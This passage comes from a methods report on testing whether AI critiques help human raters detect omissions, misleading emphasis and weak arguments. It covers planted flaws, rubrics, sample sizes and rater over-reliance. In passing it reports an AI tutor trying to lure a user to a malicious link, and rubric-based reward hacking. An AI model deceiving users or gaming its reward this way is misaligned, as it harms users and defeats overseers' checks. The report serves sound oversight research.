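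The paper reports no expert check of the raters' verdicts, so nobody knows how many raters the critiques simply persuaded. It also doesn't break the problems down by kind, so most could have been wrong dates and bad arithmetic, which a rater can check in a minute, rather than omissions or weak arguments. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters, show the critiques to only one group, and have an expert check every flaw that either group reported.

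### AI help for raters outside code

Two studies have measured what happens to raters when the AI helping them is wrong. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help. The table shows results for four of them on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. Over-reliance here means that when the AI's verdict was wrong, raters with help did significantly worse than unaided raters.

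| Help shown to raters | Accuracy | Over-reliance found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | No |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | No |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Yes |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No |

Quoted evidence was the only version that gave a significant overall gain. A critique is most like the version with reasoning and verdicts, because it states a conclusion and argues for it. So it may be worth testing a critic that only quotes the relevant passages from the answer and its source, and leaves the rater to work out what is wrong.

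Raters saw a warning that the AI could be wrong, and some groups could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still made errors by relying on it too much. With practice, unaided raters improved to 74.1% accuracy by the last round, while showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A trial with beginners is therefore a poor guide to how a critic will affect experienced raters.

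The second study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of tasks. It used questions on science, logic and long stories, as well as transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Some raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, this raised raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. When the researchers took a majority vote for each question, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

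The model had answered only 46 of the 122 questions correctly, but those 46 accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit, and the gain was statistically significant only on them.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Model was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

When the model was wrong, raters still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

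Neither study tests critiques of essays. Raters in one judged single sentences, and raters in the other answered questions with known answers. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomized trial on essays with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The assistants could adopt or edit comments suggested by an AI, and students who received the resulting feedback revised their essays better than those who got feedback from people alone. But the trial didn't measure whether the assistants judged the essays more accurately. The 2022 study of summaries still comes closest to testing a critic on prose, so anyone who wants to use a critic on essays or policy memos will have to run their own trial.

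### Make more flaws checkable first

Before the trial, an evaluator can change what the answers must contain, so that fewer of the critic's claims depend on judgment. The official who receives the drug-trial summary could require a source for every figure, a list of required content, and numbered premises for any recommendation. The argument for the drug would then look like this:

1. Patients on the drug had symptoms for 0.9 days less than patients on placebo.
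2. People at risk would benefit as much as these patients did.
3. Recovering 0.9 days sooner is worth the side effects and the cost.

Therefore, doctors should offer the drug to everyone at risk.

A critic can now object to premise 2 by number, and the rater can look up who took part in the trial. Two raters may still disagree about premise 3, but they will know exactly where they disagree. The list of required content could include "gives the main outcome in the first sentence" and "reports withdrawals in both groups". The first item reduces most of the argument about emphasis to a yes-or-no question.

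The trial has to apply the same requirements as actual use. If ordinary memos won't have numbered premises, good results on memos with numbered premises are no reason to trust the critic on ordinary ones.

Several recent projects show how to write a rubric, which is a list of scored requirements. In *PRBench* (2025), experts in law and finance wrote items that each cover one point and that most readers would agree are either true or false of an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends adding items for common mistakes, so an answer can lose points as well as gain them. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long reports, separates omissions from other faults, with 66 items on whether a report covers what it should and 35 on the quality of what it includes.

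When independent experts reviewed the PRBench rubrics, agreement on whether the items were valid was 93.9%. That is high, but it applies only to the items the rubrics included.

A rubric covers only what its author thought of, which matters most when a model trains against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they scored with the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without it. Training had improved what the rubric listed but worsened things it left out, such as factual precision and conciseness.

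A model can also write a list of questions that leaves out the main issue. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller ones for raters. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a different problem, caused by adding up points. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for reporting a drug's harms and 1 point for each of five minor details. A summary that omits the harms but includes every detail gets 5 out of 8, while one that reports the harms and a single detail gets 4. The evaluator can avoid this by failing any summary that omits the harms.

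Good rubrics are expensive. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 rubrics that passed review, or about 18 minutes and $29.50 per rubric. A rubric written by OpenAI's o3 cost 2 cents. The o3 rubrics ranked AI systems much as the clinicians' rubrics did, which may be enough for a company choosing between systems. But two rubrics that rank systems alike can still miss different omissions in a particular answer.

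Applying a rubric takes time as well. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals, raters typically needed one to two hours to grade each proposal against set criteria. A short list of required items is more realistic for a rater with 20 minutes.

### Plant the flaws and keep some answers sound

The test needs answers with known flaws, for the same reason that researchers planted bugs in code. The evaluator starts with real answers that an expert has checked slowly and considers sound, then has a writer produce versions with one planted flaw each. For an omission, the writer deletes every mention of the withdrawals. For misleading emphasis, the writer reorders true statements so that the main outcome comes last and sounds minor. To weaken an argument, the writer might change "offer it to patients like those in the trial" to "offer it to everyone at risk". The writer describes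 each flaw in a sentence, and a second expert confirms that it is a flaw.

If there is a list of required content, some of the planted omissions should be of content that isn't on it. Otherwise, the trial will measure only how well the critic checks the text against the list.

The evaluator should plant and score each kind of flaw separately, because an overall score can hide a serious weakness. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one planted error. One reviewer, AI-Scientist-v2, caught 21% of the errors overall, with a rate of 27% for errors in conclusions but only 9% for errors in findings.

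*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a design worth copying. The researchers made four copies of each paper. One was clean, to show how often a reviewer reported errors that weren't there. The other three each contained one error of each of four types, and each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. For short answers, one flaw per copy would work better, because a rater's response to one flaw could affect the search for others.

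The test needs sound answers as much as flawed ones, and some of the sound answers need to be paired with false critiques. The best source of false critiques is the critic's own output on the sound answers, once an expert has confirmed which claims are false, because those are the false claims raters will see in practice.

The closest measurement of how often people accept false claims about prose comes from translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators news translations with the errors already marked and asked them to correct the marks. The researchers had added false marks to some of the translations, each labeling a random word or two as a major error. On average, the translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. These marks came with no supporting argument,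 so a well-written false critique could easily be accepted more often.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a similar test on teaching videos. Twelve experts first scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Given a random pair of one changed and one accurate score, the experts' agreement ratings would distinguish them about 77% of the time. The researchers had to discard 8 of their 34 changed scores, in some cases because experts disagreed on the correct score or couldn't check it from the video alone. An evaluator planting flaws in essays should expect to discard at least as many.

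### Compare raters with and without the critic

The trial needs results from raters working alone, raters who see the critic's output, and the critic by itself. Comparing the last two shows whether the raters add anything to the critic's output. If aided raters find no more flaws than the critic names and accept most of its false claims, they are mostly copying it.

Raters should be assigned to work with or without the critic at random, because people differ in how they treat AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with more negative attitudes to AI changed more of its correct suggestions but were more accurate overall, because they also missed fewer of its mistakes. If raters could choose whether to use the critic, those who like AI would probably choose it, and the trial would partly measure their attitudes. No rater should see two versions of the same answer, since comparing them would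 reveal the flaw.

Both groups also need the same amount of time. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 students will each complete a review alone and lock it. They will then either read AI feedback or keep working unaided for an equal period, so a second look can't explain the difference between the groups. Locking the first review also shows which judgments the feedback changed. But people who have already committed to a verdict may rely less on the AI than raters who see its critique from the start. If raters will normally see the critique from the start, they should see it then in the main trial too.

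Raters should say what is wrong with an answer as well as score it, because a low score may have nothing to do with the planted flaw. The evaluator can then calculate three figures for each kind of flaw:

Detection = planted flaws correctly reported ÷ planted flaws in the answers

False acceptance = false claims accepted ÷ false claims shown

False alarms = sound answers marked down for that kind of flaw ÷ sound answers judged

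Unaided raters don't see the critic's claims, so the two groups can be compared only on the real flaws they detect and the false alarms they raise. Counting the false claims that aided raters accept shows how many of their errors came from the critic.

Somebody also has to decide whether a rater's comment matches the planted flaw, and this takes practice. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four researchers rated critiques of experiment designs, and their agreement was still low after two rounds of practice. On critiques of structural errors, weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, reached 0.48 in the third round and 0.77 in the fourth. The people who match comments to flaws should practice on answers outside the trial and shouldn't know which raters had the critic. For misleading emphasis, the evaluator can also ask readers what they concluded, to confirm that each planted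 flaw misleads people.

### How many answers the trial needs

Suppose unaided raters find 30% of planted omissions, and the evaluator would consider the critic worthwhile if it raised this to 45%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers each group must judge:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 163

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, and the 0.375 is the average of the two rates. Each group therefore needs 163 independently rated answers that contain an omission, or 326 in total. The trial needs another 326 for misleading emphasis and another 326 for weak arguments. To detect a smaller rise, from 30% to 40%, each group would have to judge 356 answers with each kind of flaw.

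"Independently rated" is a demanding condition. Ten verdicts from one careful rater tell the evaluator less than one verdict from each of ten raters. If each rater judges ten answers, and the correlation between verdicts by the same rater is 0.05, the number per group rises to 237:

163 × (1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 237

In the study by Xu and colleagues, all the answers with AI suggestions came from just 46 people, so the evidence is weaker than if the same number of answers had come from more people.

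To detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20%, each group must judge 199 sound answers. The same unaided judgments can serve for every kind of flaw, but the aided group needs a separate set for each kind of false claim. With three kinds of flaw, the full trial requires 978 ratings of flawed answers and 796 of sound ones. At 20 minutes each, that is about 590 hours, before adding any ratings to allow for repeated use of the same raters. Testing one kind of flaw with enough answers takes about 240 hours and is more useful than testing all three with too few to learn anything.

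Researchers can also easily overestimate the effect when choosing a sample size. Xu and colleagues based theirs on the gains that Jain and colleagues found from combining human and AI answers. Their gain was only 0.4 percentage points, and they estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. A pilot with 30 or 40 answers will show roughly how many flaws unaided raters find and how long they take, but it is too small to measure the critic's benefit.

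### Results that look better than they are

Planted flaws are often too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that AI models solved the benchmark immediately, and the researchers got good errors only once they began deleting text as well as altering it. One sign of this is that unaided raters find most of the flaws. If they find 85%, even a perfect critic can add only 15 percentage points. A clearer sign is that the critic finds a much larger share of planted flaws than of natural ones. To check this, the evaluator can ask experts to describe the flaws in about 40 untouched answers, then run the critic on the same answers. If it finds 90% of the planted omissions but only 35% of the natural ones, the planted ones were too easy.

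Edits can also leave traces, such as an "also" that refers to a deleted sentence. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to guess whether someone had tampered with a program, and found that small models struggled. To check omissions in prose, the evaluator can show people the original and the edited version, without the source, and ask which one was edited. If the edits leave few traces, people should do little better than guessing.

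Longer critiques can score well because they list more. A critic that complains about missing costs, side effects and limitations in every summary will name many planted omissions without having noticed any of them. When this happens, detection rises with the number of claims, and the critic makes much the same claims about the sound copies. If it reports missing side effects in 60% of the summaries that omit them and 50% of those that include them, its complaints barely depend on the text. The evaluator can compare critics fairly by scoring only the first three claims from each, and should also record how long raters take. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on AI reviews at a large computing conference, found that people valued the reviews' thoroughness but complained of nitpicking and the extra work of reading them.

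The most worrying problem is when raters defer to the critic, because the main result can still look excellent. In this invented example, the critic identifies 60% of the planted omissions.

| | Unaided raters | Aided raters |
|---|---|---|
| **All planted omissions found** | **30%** | **45%** |
| Those the critic named | 32% | 66% |
| Those the critic missed | 27% | 14% |
| **Sound answers wrongly marked down** | **8%** | **27%** |

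The critic produced the rise from 30% to 45% that the evaluator hoped for. But of the omissions the critic missed, aided raters found only half as many as unaided raters did, which suggests that they stopped looking once they had read the critique. They also marked down more than three times as many sound answers. Training on those ratings would penalize the model for omissions that existed only in the critique.

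Unusually close agreement can be another sign of deference. In a very small test by Wang and colleagues, four people who had read the same AI critique of a conference paper scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four see the paper more clearly, or it may have pulled their scores together. We can't tell which from a single critique.

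An average can hide a few raters who defer to the critic, so the evaluator should check how often each rater accepts false claims. Half of the English–German translators that Riley and colleagues studied kept no more than 13.5% of the false marks, but one kept 78.8%. If a few raters accept almost everything, they need more training or different work. If everyone accepts about a quarter of the false claims, the claims are probably too hard to check, and the critic needs to supply better evidence.
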